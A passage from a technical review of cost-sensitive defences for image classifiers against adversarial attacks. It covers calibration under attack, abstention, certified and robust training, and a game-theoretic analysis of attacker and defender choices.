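Even a useless model can have an ECE of zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that guessing according to how common each label is achieves this. On ImageNet, such a model would give each class a probability of 0.1% for every image. The sensitive classes would have a combined probability of 10%, so the minimum-cost rule would always output a sensitive label. The average cost would again be 4.70, about twice that of the imperfectly calibrated ResNeXt-101.

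Perez-Lebel and colleagues work out what miscalibration costs in a two-class problem. Take all the inputs to which the model gives probability p, and let c be the share of them that are truly positive. If p and c lie on the same side of the threshold t, the miscalibration costs nothing, because the decision is the right one anyway. If they lie on opposite sides, it costs

(FP + FN) × |c − t|

per input, where FP and FN are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss. For the earlier scan that the model put at 2% when the truth was 4%, this comes to 3.2, the gap between the costs of 8 and 4.8. A model that gives 60% when the truth is 80% is off by ten times as much and loses nothing.

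They tested the formula on six language models and 14 datasets of hate speech, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. It explained 88% of the variation in how much recalibration helped, while the ECE and three similar measures explained very little. The drop in ECE from 0.055 to 0.016 in the RAND study is therefore poor evidence for or against a cost saving, and the near-zero saving on unaltered images is less surprising than it seems.

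*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) restates a known theorem about two-class probabilities. Over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, the most that reprocessing the probabilities could save lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. This is a useful guarantee when the stakes are modest. But if a miss costs 200, the upper limit is 200 times larger, so an ECE of 0.016 allows an avoidable cost of up to 6.4 per image, which is more than the RAND defender's whole cost of 2.35 on clean images.

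Recalibration also can't separate inputs that the model scores alike. Suppose a hundred scans all get 2%, but half have a true probability of malignancy of 0% and the other half 4%. The model is perfectly calibrated here, and the rule labels every scan "benign", at an average cost of 4. A model that could tell the halves apart would label the second half "malignant", for an average cost of 2.4. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true probabilities behind one score the grouping loss, and show that it does the most harm near the threshold, which is where a maxi-min attack moves its images. An altered scan of a tumour and an unaltered benign scan can both get 2%, and temperature scaling will still give them the same probability.

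### Calibration when someone is attacking it

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used for calibration come from the same distribution as the images the model will meet later. An attacker breaks this assumption. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) altered ImageNet images by at most 2 levels per pixel without changing the predicted label. The calibration error of an ordinary network rose from 3.70% to 47.23%, with no change in accuracy. For an adversarially trained network, the strongest attack of that size raised it from 9.03% to 13.54%. The RAND networks were also adversarially trained, but the attacks on them could change the label and alter each pixel by up to eight times as much.

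A temperature fitted before the attack does little to help. Obadinma attacked a network to make it underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the network's ECE from 0.052 to 0.034 before the attack, but after the attack the ECE was 0.643 with temperature scaling and 0.606 without.

The defence that did best there, at 0.218, would probably be a bad choice for a minimum-cost defender. It is based on the assumption that low confidence from an accurate network is a sign of attack, so it scales low confidences back up. This sharpening shrinks the small probabilities, including those on sensitive classes, and so would turn false alarms back into misses. Nobody seems to have tested the defence with a cost matrix, but it shows how a method could improve the ECE and still increase the defender's cost.

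*The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the same attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), attacks on a detector of AI-generated images raised the share of fakes that passed as real from 1.0% to 35.6%. The ECE reached about 0.25, and the detector was overconfident on the fakes it got wrong. A minimum-cost rule protects least against errors like these, because it offers no protection once the probability of the dangerous class falls below the threshold.

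In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to bound the calibration error under attack. Their bound for each confidence bin is the sum of the calibration error on clean images, an allowance for the limited sample, and an estimate of how far a small alteration can move the confidence. They tested it on 11 medical imaging tasks. Where the test images resembled the ones used for fitting, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. The obvious alternative of measuring the error on attacked images and assuming it won't get worse held in fewer than half.

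However, the bounds are typically 0.3 to 0.5 above or below the error they are meant to limit, which is too loose to show whether a probability is above 2%. They also cover only the top class. Because Fillioux and colleagues estimate the possible movement from the gradient at the original image, the bounds are approximate, not proven. They call the work an exploratory first step, which seems fair.

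### Declining to answer

The defender can also refuse to label an image and pass it to a person. Hartnett and colleagues didn't include this option, but it can be added to their framework as one more row in the cost matrix, with the same cost r in every column. Since the probabilities add up to one, the expected cost of abstaining is always r, so the lowest expected cost can never be above r.

If a specialist's reading costs r = 2 in the screening example, the defender should predict "benign" when the probability of malignancy is under 1%, predict "malignant" when it is over 60%, and abstain in between, where either prediction would have an expected cost above 2. A tumour is now missed only if its predicted probability falls below 1%, compared with 2.4% under the old rule, and many scans that would have been false alarms at a cost of 5 go to the specialist for 2. Abstaining is worthwhile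 only if r is less than 4.88, the expected cost at the old threshold. *ATRO* (2020), which trains classifiers to abstain under attack, sets the cost of both kinds of error to 1, so the same condition requires abstaining to cost less than one half.

Abstention caps the expected cost at r, but this expectation uses the model's own probabilities, which the attacker controls. If an attacker pushes a malignant scan's predicted probability of malignancy below 1%, the defender still outputs "benign" and incurs the cost of 200. Abstention therefore weakens the maxi-min attack, whose objective can't rise above r, more than it weakens a targeted attack that reaches its target.

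It also gives the attacker a new goal, which is to force an abstention by moving the probability of malignancy to somewhere between 1% and 60%. This looks easy. On CIFAR-100, Obadinma's underconfidence attack cut a network's average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5% without changing its labels, using about 74 queries per image and no access to the network's internals. From a starting confidence of 90%, lowering it by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it by the same amount took 36.5. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a photograph of a Samoyed dog that the network still labels correctly after the attack, but with a confidence of 2.3%. Images altered by underconfidence attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary adversarial examples. One detector separated ordinary black-box attacks from clean images fairly well (an AUC of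 90, where 50 is chance) but scored only 54 against the underconfidence attack.

If every abstention costs 2, an attacker who forces one on every image inflicts an average cost of 2, which is less than any of the ten-step attacks inflicted on the RAND defender. But this assumes that r stays fixed however many abstentions there are. If a hospital has enough specialists for 100 scans a day and the classifier abstains on 1,000, the other 900 have to wait or be decided by the old rule. A realistic r would therefore rise with the number of abstentions, and the cost of one image would depend on what the attacker had done to the others. Emde and colleagues describe a related danger, in which an attacker disturbs a model's calibration until the people monitoring it take it out of service.

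Researchers disagree about how to score an abstention. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that in many safety-critical uses abstaining on an adversarial example does less harm than mislabelling it, and they start from a classifier that abstains on everything within a set distance of its decision boundary. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) makes the penalty for abstaining depend on how much the attacker altered the input. A test can then be strict about refusals on nearly untouched images, which an attacker would use to flood the specialists, and lenient about refusals on heavily altered ones. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between robustness and performance on honest inputs, however the defender chooses the region in which to abstain.

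## Can training and certification protect against the costly errors?

Changing the prediction rule leaves the network as easy to fool as before. A defender who can retrain the network can also make the costly errors harder to cause. Ordinary robust training tries to prevent every error, but even the best ImageNet classifier on the *RobustBench* leaderboard fails on nearly four images in ten under small alterations. Because robustness is so limited, it makes sense to focus training on preventing the errors that do the most harm.

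Much of this work also measures success with certificates instead of attacks. A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated size can cause a given error, so it gives an upper bound on the damage, while an attack gives only a lower bound.

### Ruling out one error at a time

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) combines certificates with a cost matrix. It builds on a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that checks one wrong label at a time. For an image of a handwritten 4, for example, the method checks whether any alteration inside the box could make the network label it 9. If the margin, which is the score of 4 minus the score of 9, stays positive everywhere in the box, no alteration inside it can cause that error.

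Finding the lowest margin exactly is intractable because each unit of the network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which puts a kink in its graph. The method computes the range of inputs that each unit can receive, then replaces the kinked line with a triangle that contains it. Suppose a unit's input can lie between −1 and 3. At an input of 0 the real unit outputs 0, while the relaxed unit may output anything from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed network's possible outputs include all of the real network's, and finding its lowest margin is a linear programme. Wong and Kolter derived a lower bound on this margin that is fast to compute, written J(x, B) for image x and wrong label B. If J is positive, no alteration in the box can produce label B, but if it is negative, the image may or may not be vulnerable.

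Zhang and Evans define two measures from this bound. When the matrix only marks each error as costly or harmless, they use the cost-sensitive robust error. This is the share of test images, among those with at least one costly wrong label, for which the proof fails on at least one such label. When the costs vary, they use the robust cost, which adds up the costs of all the wrong labels that the proof can't rule out for each image, then averages these sums over the images. An image with two such labels, costing 200 and 5, contributes 205, although an attacker can cause only one error at a time.

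The training objective has two parts:

loss = average of ℓ(x, y) over all images + α × sum over classes y of the average, over images of class y, of log[ 1 + sum over B of C(B, y) × exp(−J(x, B)) ]

The first part is the ordinary training loss ℓ on unaltered images, which keeps the network accurate. The second part penalises costly errors that the proof can't rule out by a wide enough margin. Harmless errors have C(B, y) = 0, so they add nothing to this penalty. Averaging within each class keeps common classes from outweighing rare ones, and α sets how much accuracy the defender will give up for robustness.

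For an image with one costly wrong label of cost 10, the penalty is about 0.40 if J is 3 and 3.34 if J is −1. Multiplying a cost by some factor has the same effect on the penalty as lowering J by the factor's logarithm. A cost of 200 therefore asks for a margin only 5.3 points larger than a cost of 1 does. (The loss of Fathony and colleagues is far more demanding, since there the required lead equals the cost itself.)

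### Fewer errors to prevent, larger gains

Zhang and Evans tested the method on small networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 2 levels out of 255. With ten classes there are 90 possible errors, and they varied how many counted as costly. The last two columns give the cost-sensitive robust error.

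| costly errors | how many of the 90 | trained against all errors | trained against costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST: 4 labelled 9** | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| **MNIST: 8 labelled anything else** | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| **MNIST: the ten hardest to prevent** | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| **MNIST: any even digit mislabelled** | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| **CIFAR-10: frog labelled bird** | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
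| **CIFAR-10: dog labelled anything else** | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| **CIFAR-10: animal labelled vehicle** | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The gains shrink as more errors count as costly. When only one pair of classes was involved, training against the costly error removed at least 90% of the uncertified images in both examples. When half of all errors were marked as costly, it removed less than a third. The gains are also smaller when the costly errors are harder to prevent. On MNIST, the reduction was 56% for ten randomly chosen errors and 37% for the ten hardest.

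This protection did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In the frog test, the overall error rate fell from 31.80% to 27.88%. The comparison network had to resist all 90 errors, which is hard for a small network, and removing most of that requirement left more capacity for ordinary classification.

Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, to model a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Changing a digit to a larger one costs the square of the difference, and changing it to a smaller one costs nothing. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

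In an appendix, Zhang and Evans examined a network with ordinary cost-sensitive training, which weighs errors by cost but ignores attackers. Its average cost on unaltered images was 0.016, compared with 0.054 for a standard network, but both had a robust cost of 85.197. Adding up the cost of every wrong digit for every test image gives exactly that figure, so the method had failed to prove anything about either network. This doesn't show that an attacker would succeed every time, so it is weaker evidence than Zhang and Evans need for their conclusion that ordinary cost-sensitive training does nothing for robustness. In the RAND study, where the networks did have robust training, switching to minimum-cost prediction was enough to cut the cost of a maxi-min attack by three quarters.

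### Randomised smoothing

Zhang and Evans wrote that their technique works only for toy models. Certificates computed by tracking the box through a network layer by layer still scale poorly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports experiments on datasets from MNIST up to TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a route that works for a network of any size, because it treats the network as a black box:

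1. Make many copies of the image and add random bell-curve noise, with standard deviation σ (sigma), to every pixel of each copy.
2. Let the network label every copy.
3. Output the label that gets the most votes.

A small alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance that is short compared with the cloud's width. Most of the cloud stays where it was, so the votes can't change much. To say how much, write Φ⁻¹(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, for example, and Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. If a label has a vote share p, an alteration of length d can move Φ⁻¹(p) up or down by at most d/σ. The winning label is safe until its falling value could meet the rising value of the runner-up, which gives the certified radius:

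radius = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(share of the winner) − Φ⁻¹(share of the runner-up) ]

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the certified region is a ball. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone. The defender doesn't know the exact shares and must estimate them from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

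### The cost-sensitive certified radius

In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace the runner-up's share in the formula with the highest share among the costly wrong labels.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the correct label gets 80% of the votes. A harmless wrong label gets 15%, a costly one gets 2%, and other harmless labels share the rest. The values of Φ⁻¹ are 0.84, −1.04 and −2.05 for the three named labels, so

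- standard radius = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47
- cost-sensitive radius = 0.25 × (0.84 + 2.05) = 0.72

An alteration of length 0.6 might therefore change the label, but only to a harmless one.

The cost-sensitive radius is never smaller than the standard one. The costly labels are a subset of the wrong labels, so the highest share among them can't exceed the highest share among all wrong labels. The two radii are equal if the runner-up is costly, which is always the case when every wrong label is costly, as in any task with only two classes. In the RAND setting, the cost-sensitive radius would probably be only slightly larger for sensitive images, since most of their wrong labels are costly.

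Xin and colleagues define the radius for an image whose true class is known, as it is in a test set but not for a new scan. A clinic could apply the same calculation to the label that the smoothed network gives a new scan. If that label is A, the clinic would look along row A of the cost matrix for the true classes that have a high cost when labelled A. If no alteration within the radius could make the network choose one of those classes over A, the network would not have given the scan any of those labels before an attacker altered it by up to that amount.

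The calculation works on any network, but a network trained for the purpose gives larger radii. Xin and colleagues' training method, Margin-CS, adds a penalty for each image with a small certified radius, and weights that penalty by cost for the sensitive images. The vote counts have no usable gradient, so training uses the network's probabilities, averaged over the noisy copies.

### Results on photographs and skin lesions

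The main experiments use σ = 0.5 and require a certified radius above 0.5. The table compares Margin-CS with existing methods for training smoothed networks, and with versions of those methods that give the sensitive images more weight. Each figure is the share of sensitive test images with a certificate against all of their costly labels. The first two columns each show the best method of their kind.

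| costly error | existing methods | with extra weight | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10: cat mislabelled** | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| **CIFAR-10: cat labelled dog** | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| **Imagenette: petrol pump mislabelled** | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| **ImageNet: street sign mislabelled** | 70.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| **ImageNet: traffic light mislabelled** | 67.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
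| **Skin lesions: malignant labelled benign** | 21.1% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

(Imagenette is a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.)

Extra weight alone achieves nearly all of the improvement for cats in general. Margin-CS adds more when only one error is costly. The ImageNet rows show that the method runs on large images, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so the gap between 70% and 84% is seven street-sign images. Accuracy over all ImageNet classes also fell, from 57.1% to 53.4% in the street-sign test.

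Xin and colleagues also compared their method with that of Zhang and Evans, on cats labelled as dogs with σ = 0.25. The certified shares were almost the same, 93.5% and 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% for Margin-CS and only 61.2% for the older method.

The medical test is the closest to the screening example. It uses HAM10k, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, with a cost of 10 for labelling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. Margin-CS had an accuracy of 83.2% and caught 41.3% of the malignant lesions. One of the existing methods had almost the same accuracy, 83.1%, but caught only 0.8% of them, so accuracy barely reflects the difference between the two methods. Since the task has only two classes, the cost-sensitive radius is the same as the standard one, and the improvement must come from the training.

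The best network missed 59% of malignant lesions in unaltered images. Its robust cost was 1.17, compared with 1.41 for the best existing method. Roughly one lesion in six in the collection is malignant. If the robust cost is an average over all lesions, as the published figures suggest, a program that labelled every lesion malignant would have a robust cost of about 0.83, since altering an image could not change its answer. As with the 4.70 benchmark for ImageNet, the trained network would then do worse than a constant answer.

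A likely reason is that the smoothed network outputs the label with the most votes, which in a two-class task means a threshold of one half. With costs of 10 and 1, the least-cost threshold is about 9%. Smoothing doesn't require a majority vote. Cohen and colleagues mention a more general theorem, under which the same limit on movement holds for the average of any output between 0 and 1. That covers the probability of malignancy averaged over the noisy copies. For a malignant scan with average probability p and a threshold t, the certified radius becomes

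radius = σ × [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t) ]

With σ = 0.5 and p = 80%, the radius is 0.42 at a threshold of one half and 1.41 at the 2.4% threshold of the screening example. The same change in threshold reduces the radius for a benign scan with a 1% probability of malignancy from 1.16 to 0.18. The least-cost rule thus moves certified protection from benign scans to malignant ones without retraining.

### Training without certificates

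Most robust training provides no certificates. The defender trains the network on altered images and can give more weight to the classes that matter.

Shen and colleagues, who had the banknote reader in mind, protect one class at a time. Their matrix sets a cost of 10 for every error that involves the protected class, in either direction, and 1 for every other error, so a miss can't cost more than a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, protecting the cat class raised accuracy on cats under PGD from 2.7% to 21.5%, and protecting the aeroplane class raised accuracy on aeroplanes from 21.9% to 54.9%. But the comparison network had no robust training, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the costs.

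The protection also failed against a stronger attack, by Carlini and Wagner, which cut accuracy on the protected class to zero, whichever class was protected. Shen and colleagues suspect that their training had obscured the gradients that PGD relies on. On CIFAR-100, with a deeper network, the training brought almost no gain under any attack. Results like these are the main argument for certificates.

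A larger body of work protects whichever class is weakest. Robust training leaves large gaps in accuracy between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network that labels 71.9% of ships correctly under PGD but only 21.2% of cats. Some earlier methods treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the class with the highest loss and the defender trains the network against that choice. This resembles the matrix game in which an opponent picks the true class, except that training changes the payoffs.

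An opponent who always picks the single worst class makes training unstable. Zhi and colleagues therefore let the opponent choose probabilities for the classes but keep them within a set distance, η (eta), of an even split. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared differences from the even split, each divided by the even share. The opponent's best choice then has a simple formula, and the training loss becomes

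loss = mean of the class losses + √(η × variance of the class losses)

Suppose three classes have losses of 1, 1 and 4, and η is 0.5. The mean is 2 and the variance is 2, so the training loss is 3. The opponent puts a sixth of the weight on each of the easy classes and two thirds on the hard one.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, this raised the weakest class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.8% to 32.3%, while the average over all classes fell from 47.0% to 46.6%. On CIFAR-100, the weakest class's accuracy rose from 1% to 2%, or one more image out of a hundred.

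The weakest class need not be the costly one. If cats are hard to recognise and harmless to miss, the method still devotes robustness to cats. Multiplying each class's loss by the cost of missing that class could fix this, but it would still ignore which wrong label the network gives. Sun and colleagues, whose work *FERD* (2025) summarises, at least distinguish classes that attackers easily push images out of from classes that they easily push images into. These correspond to the columns and rows of a cost matrix, respectively.

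Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the gaps on ImageNet. Robust training raised a network's error on unaltered images from 20.9% to 32.2%, and the standard deviation of the error across classes from 15.7 to 17.8 percentage points. Adding training labels for how each image had been altered lowered these to 26.7% and 16.8 points. It also seemed to cut the error under a 40-step PGD attack from 70.3% to 32.7%. That is hard to believe, because it would mean 67% accuracy with changes of nearly 8 levels per pixel, while the best ImageNet model on the *RobustBench* leaderboard reached about 62% with changes of 4. Obscured gradients seem a more likely explanation than real robustness, and AutoAttack would be a better test.

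### The errors left unprotected

Protecting one class tends to increase errors on others. When Xin and colleagues protected cats on CIFAR-10, their network mislabelled 11.1% of unaltered cat images, compared with 40.1% under the best-known method that maximises the radius. But the share of dogs labelled "cat" rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Other errors on dogs fell from 17.4% to 9.2%, so the total share of dogs mislabelled rose from 31% to 53.5%.

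The network therefore protects cats partly by predicting "cat" more often, much as a minimum-cost defender predicts "malignant" more often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. For cats and dogs alone, in equal numbers, 29 fewer missed cats per hundred come with 22.5 more mislabelled dogs per hundred. This is worthwhile if the two errors cost the same, and very worthwhile if a missed cat costs 40 times as much as a mislabelled dog. Xin and colleagues call the extra errors on dogs acceptable in their setting, but they had set the cost of those errors to zero. In practice, false alarms usually cost something. Under the RAND matrix, a network that never missed a sensitive image but labelled all the other images as sensitive too would still cost at least 4.50 per image.

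The certified share for a protected class can mislead on its own, because a network that labels everything "cat" has a certified share of 100% for cats. It is meaningful only alongside the error rates of the other classes. *GF-Score* (2026) can give a fuller picture by estimating certified robustness for each class of an existing network, without retraining it or running attacks.

Overall accuracy can also hide the trade-off. When Xin and colleagues increased the weight of the robustness terms sixfold in one series of runs, the certified share for cats rose from 22% to 81% and overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Each class is only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so that 11-point drop could include a much larger one in a single class.

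Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes, and that training on noisy images doesn't necessarily fix this. When a class has a small region surrounded by other classes, most noisy copies of an image near the boundary fall outside the region, and the vote goes to a neighbouring class. If the surrounded class is a rare and dangerous disease, smoothing alone can cause the error that the defender most wants to avoid.

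*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make certified robustness more even across classes. It proves a bound on the worst class's error that grows with the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often the network gives each wrong label to each class. The training method penalises that eigenvalue. Because the matrix weights all errors equally, the method protects against poor robustness in a single class but not against costly errors.

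### How far a certificate reaches

The certified alterations are much smaller than those in the RAND study. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If an attacker changes each of them by the full 16 levels, the alteration has a length of about 24. The ImageNet certificates of Xin and colleagues cover alterations up to a length of 0.5, which is a third of one level per number if the attacker spreads the change evenly. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. None of these certificates covers an attacker who can change every number by up to 16 levels, as in the RAND study.

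*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, so many images without a certificate may be safe. For a given network and box, the real damage lies between what the best known attack achieves and what the certificate can't exclude. That gap is wide on large images.

Real attackers also don't keep to small changes. Cropping or masking, as on the phishing pages that NIST describes, can change an image by far more than any certified radius, so a proof about small changes to every pixel doesn't apply to a logo with a corner missing. Certification could still be useful where something physically limits the attacker, such as a sensor that accepts only small disturbances, but the defender would have to show that this limit matches the changes that the proof covers.

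Certificates for test images also do not cover attackers who tamper with the training data, a threat that *From Approximation to Emergence* treats separately. An attacker could plant examples that train a network to label a scan "benign" whenever a small bright patch appears in the corner. The network could still have a valid certificate for every clean test image, because adding the patch moves the image outside the certified radius.

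## How is the contest written as a finite zero-sum game, and what is its equilibrium?

Calibration helps a minimum-cost defender against maxi-min attacks but hurts it against targeted ones, so the best choice for each side depends on what the other does. Hartnett and colleagues therefore collect their white-box results in a payoff matrix and solve the resulting game.

### The payoff matrix

The defender chooses maximum-probability or minimum-cost prediction, with or without calibration, which gives four options. The attacker chooses one of the three attacks and generates it using a calibrated or uncalibrated network, which gives six. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the average cost per image, which the attacker gains and the defender loses.

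| | random target | random target, calibrated | cost-targeted | cost-targeted, calibrated | maxi-min | maxi-min, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **maximum-probability** | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| **maximum-probability, calibrated** | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| **minimum-cost** | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| **minimum-cost, calibrated** | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.38 | **3.39** |

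The top two rows are the same because temperature scaling never changes which class is most probable, so the defender has only three distinct options. All entries come from ten-step attacks on ResNeXt-101.

The six entries in which neither side calibrates are averages over all 50,000 validation images. The other eighteen exclude the 5,000 images used to fit the temperature, which makes a small difference. On unaltered images, the average cost of maximum-probability prediction was 6.47 over the full set and 6.50 over the smaller one, although the predictions were identical.

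### Solving it

Calibrated maxi-min has the highest entry in every row, so it is a dominant strategy for the attacker. The defender's best response is calibrated minimum-cost prediction, which has the lowest of the four entries in the last column (13.97, 13.97, 4.16 and 3.39). This pair is a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its choice alone: the attacker would get at most 3.38 from any other attack, and the defender would lose at least 4.16 under any other rule. The value of the game is 3.39.

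Comparing the players' guarantees gives the same answer. The maximum costs of the rules, from the top row down, are 13.97, 13.97, 4.16 and 3.39, so the defender can keep the cost to at most 3.39. The minimum yields of the attacks, from left to right, are 2.94, 2.95, 2.98, 3.00, 3.38 and 3.39, so the attacker can secure at least 3.39.

This equilibrium is unique, even with mixed strategies. An attacker who gave any probability to another attack would do better by moving that probability to calibrated maxi-min, whatever the defender did. The defender has only one best response to calibrated maxi-min.

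The defender has no dominant strategy. Minimum-cost prediction beats maximum-probability prediction against every attack, and its worst result (4.16) is less than half the other rule's best (8.43). But whether to calibrate depends on the attack. Calibration raises the defender's cost by 0.25 to 0.27 under the targeted attacks, and lowers it by 0.12 under the uncalibrated maxi-min attack and by 0.77 under the calibrated one.

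A defender may doubt that the attacker will play the dominant strategy, calibrated maxi-min. Suppose the attacker plays it with probability p and otherwise uses the calibrated cost-targeted attack. The defender does better by calibrating if 0.77p is more than 0.25(1 − p), that is, if p is above about 25%. So calibrating can be the better choice even if the attacker will probably use the weaker attack.

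### Smaller versions of the game

Deleting rows or columns shows what each option is worth:

| options left in the game | defender's equilibrium choice | attacker's equilibrium choice | value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **all** | minimum-cost, calibrated | maxi-min, calibrated | 3.39 |
| **no maxi-min attacks** | minimum-cost | cost-targeted, calibrated | 3.00 |
| **no minimum-cost prediction** | maximum-probability | maxi-min, calibrated | 13.97 |
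| **only the defender can calibrate** | minimum-cost, calibrated | maxi-min | 3.38 |
| **only the attacker can calibrate** | minimum-cost | maxi-min, calibrated | 4.16 |
| **neither side can calibrate** | minimum-cost | maxi-min | 3.50 |

Without the maxi-min attacks, uncalibrated minimum-cost prediction becomes a dominant strategy for the defender. The advice to calibrate therefore depends entirely on an attack that Hartnett and colleagues had just introduced. A defender who had solved the game with only the older attacks would have left the probabilities uncalibrated and expected a cost of at most 3.00, but the new attack would have raised it to 4.16.

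Letting the attacker calibrate raises the game's value by 0.66 (from 3.50 to 4.16) if the defender can't calibrate, but by only 0.01 if the defender can. The value is 3.39 when both can calibrate, compared with 3.50 when neither can, so calibration helps the defender slightly overall.

The published results for the two black-box networks cover only uncalibrated attacks and predictions, so they provide only a partial check. In both of these smaller games, the equilibrium again pairs minimum-cost prediction with the maxi-min attack, with values of 3.66 and 3.99.

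### Which choices the data settle

The payoffs are averages over a sample, so the solved game only estimates the game over all the images the classifier might receive. In the equilibrium row, the two maxi-min entries are 3.38 ± 0.10 and 3.39 ± 0.14.

To compare two entries, one needs the interval for their difference. This depends on how strongly the two errors are correlated, which the published averages do not reveal. The errors probably are correlated, since the attacks alter the same images. But the interval can't be narrower than the difference between the two half-widths, which it equals if the errors move exactly together, or wider than their sum, which it equals if they move exactly opposite ways. Those limits are enough to settle several of the comparisons:

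| choice | difference in cost | narrowest possible interval | widest possible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **attacker calibrates maxi-min, against the calibrated minimum-cost defender** | 0.01 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.24 |
| **attacker prefers calibrated maxi-min to calibrated cost-targeted, against the same defender** | 0.14 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.20 |
| **minimum-cost defender calibrates, against calibrated maxi-min** | 0.77 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.35 |
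| **minimum-cost defender calibrates, against uncalibrated maxi-min** | 0.12 | ± 0.06 | ± 0.26 |
| **minimum-cost defender doesn't calibrate, against calibrated cost-targeted** | 0.25 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.15 |

Whatever the correlation, it is unclear whether the attacker does better by calibrating in the equilibrium row. The defender clearly does better by calibrating against the calibrated maxi-min attack and by not calibrating against the calibrated cost-targeted attack, also at any correlation, which confirms that the defender has no dominant strategy.

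If the cost-targeted attack really does more damage than either maxi-min attack to a calibrated minimum-cost defender, as the second row of this table suggests, the best responses form a cycle and the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The interval around the estimated difference of 0.14 excludes zero only if the correlation between the errors is above about 0.2. A correlation that high seems likely, because an image that one attack turns into a miss is probably an easy target for the other, but this is an assumption.

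Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, study how many samples it takes to identify a pure equilibrium when every observation of a payoff is noisy. Only the entries in the equilibrium's own row and column matter. The number of samples needed grows with

sum of 1 / (gap)²

where each gap is the difference between the equilibrium entry and another entry in its row or column. (An earlier paper had shown that no method can need fewer, and Maiti and colleagues' method comes close to that limit.) In the RAND game the sum is about 10,170. The gap of 0.01 between the two maxi-min attacks contributes 10,000, the four targeted attacks contribute about 170 together, and the defender's three alternatives contribute less than 2. The formula assumes equal noise in all entries, which isn't quite true here, but nearly all the difficulty clearly lies in one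 choice by the attacker.

An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. Narrowing the interval for that difference to 0.01 would take about 720,000 images in the best case and 13 million if the errors were independent, whereas ImageNet's validation set has 50,000.

Adding images until the two entries separate would also require a different kind of interval. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, and repeated checking makes an apparent difference more likely to arise by chance. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so they remain valid when earlier results determine where to sample next.

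### How wrong the solution could be

When two attacks have nearly equal payoffs, the attacker loses little by choosing the wrong one. Asking how much either side could gain by departing from the estimated equilibrium is therefore more useful than asking whether that equilibrium is exactly right.

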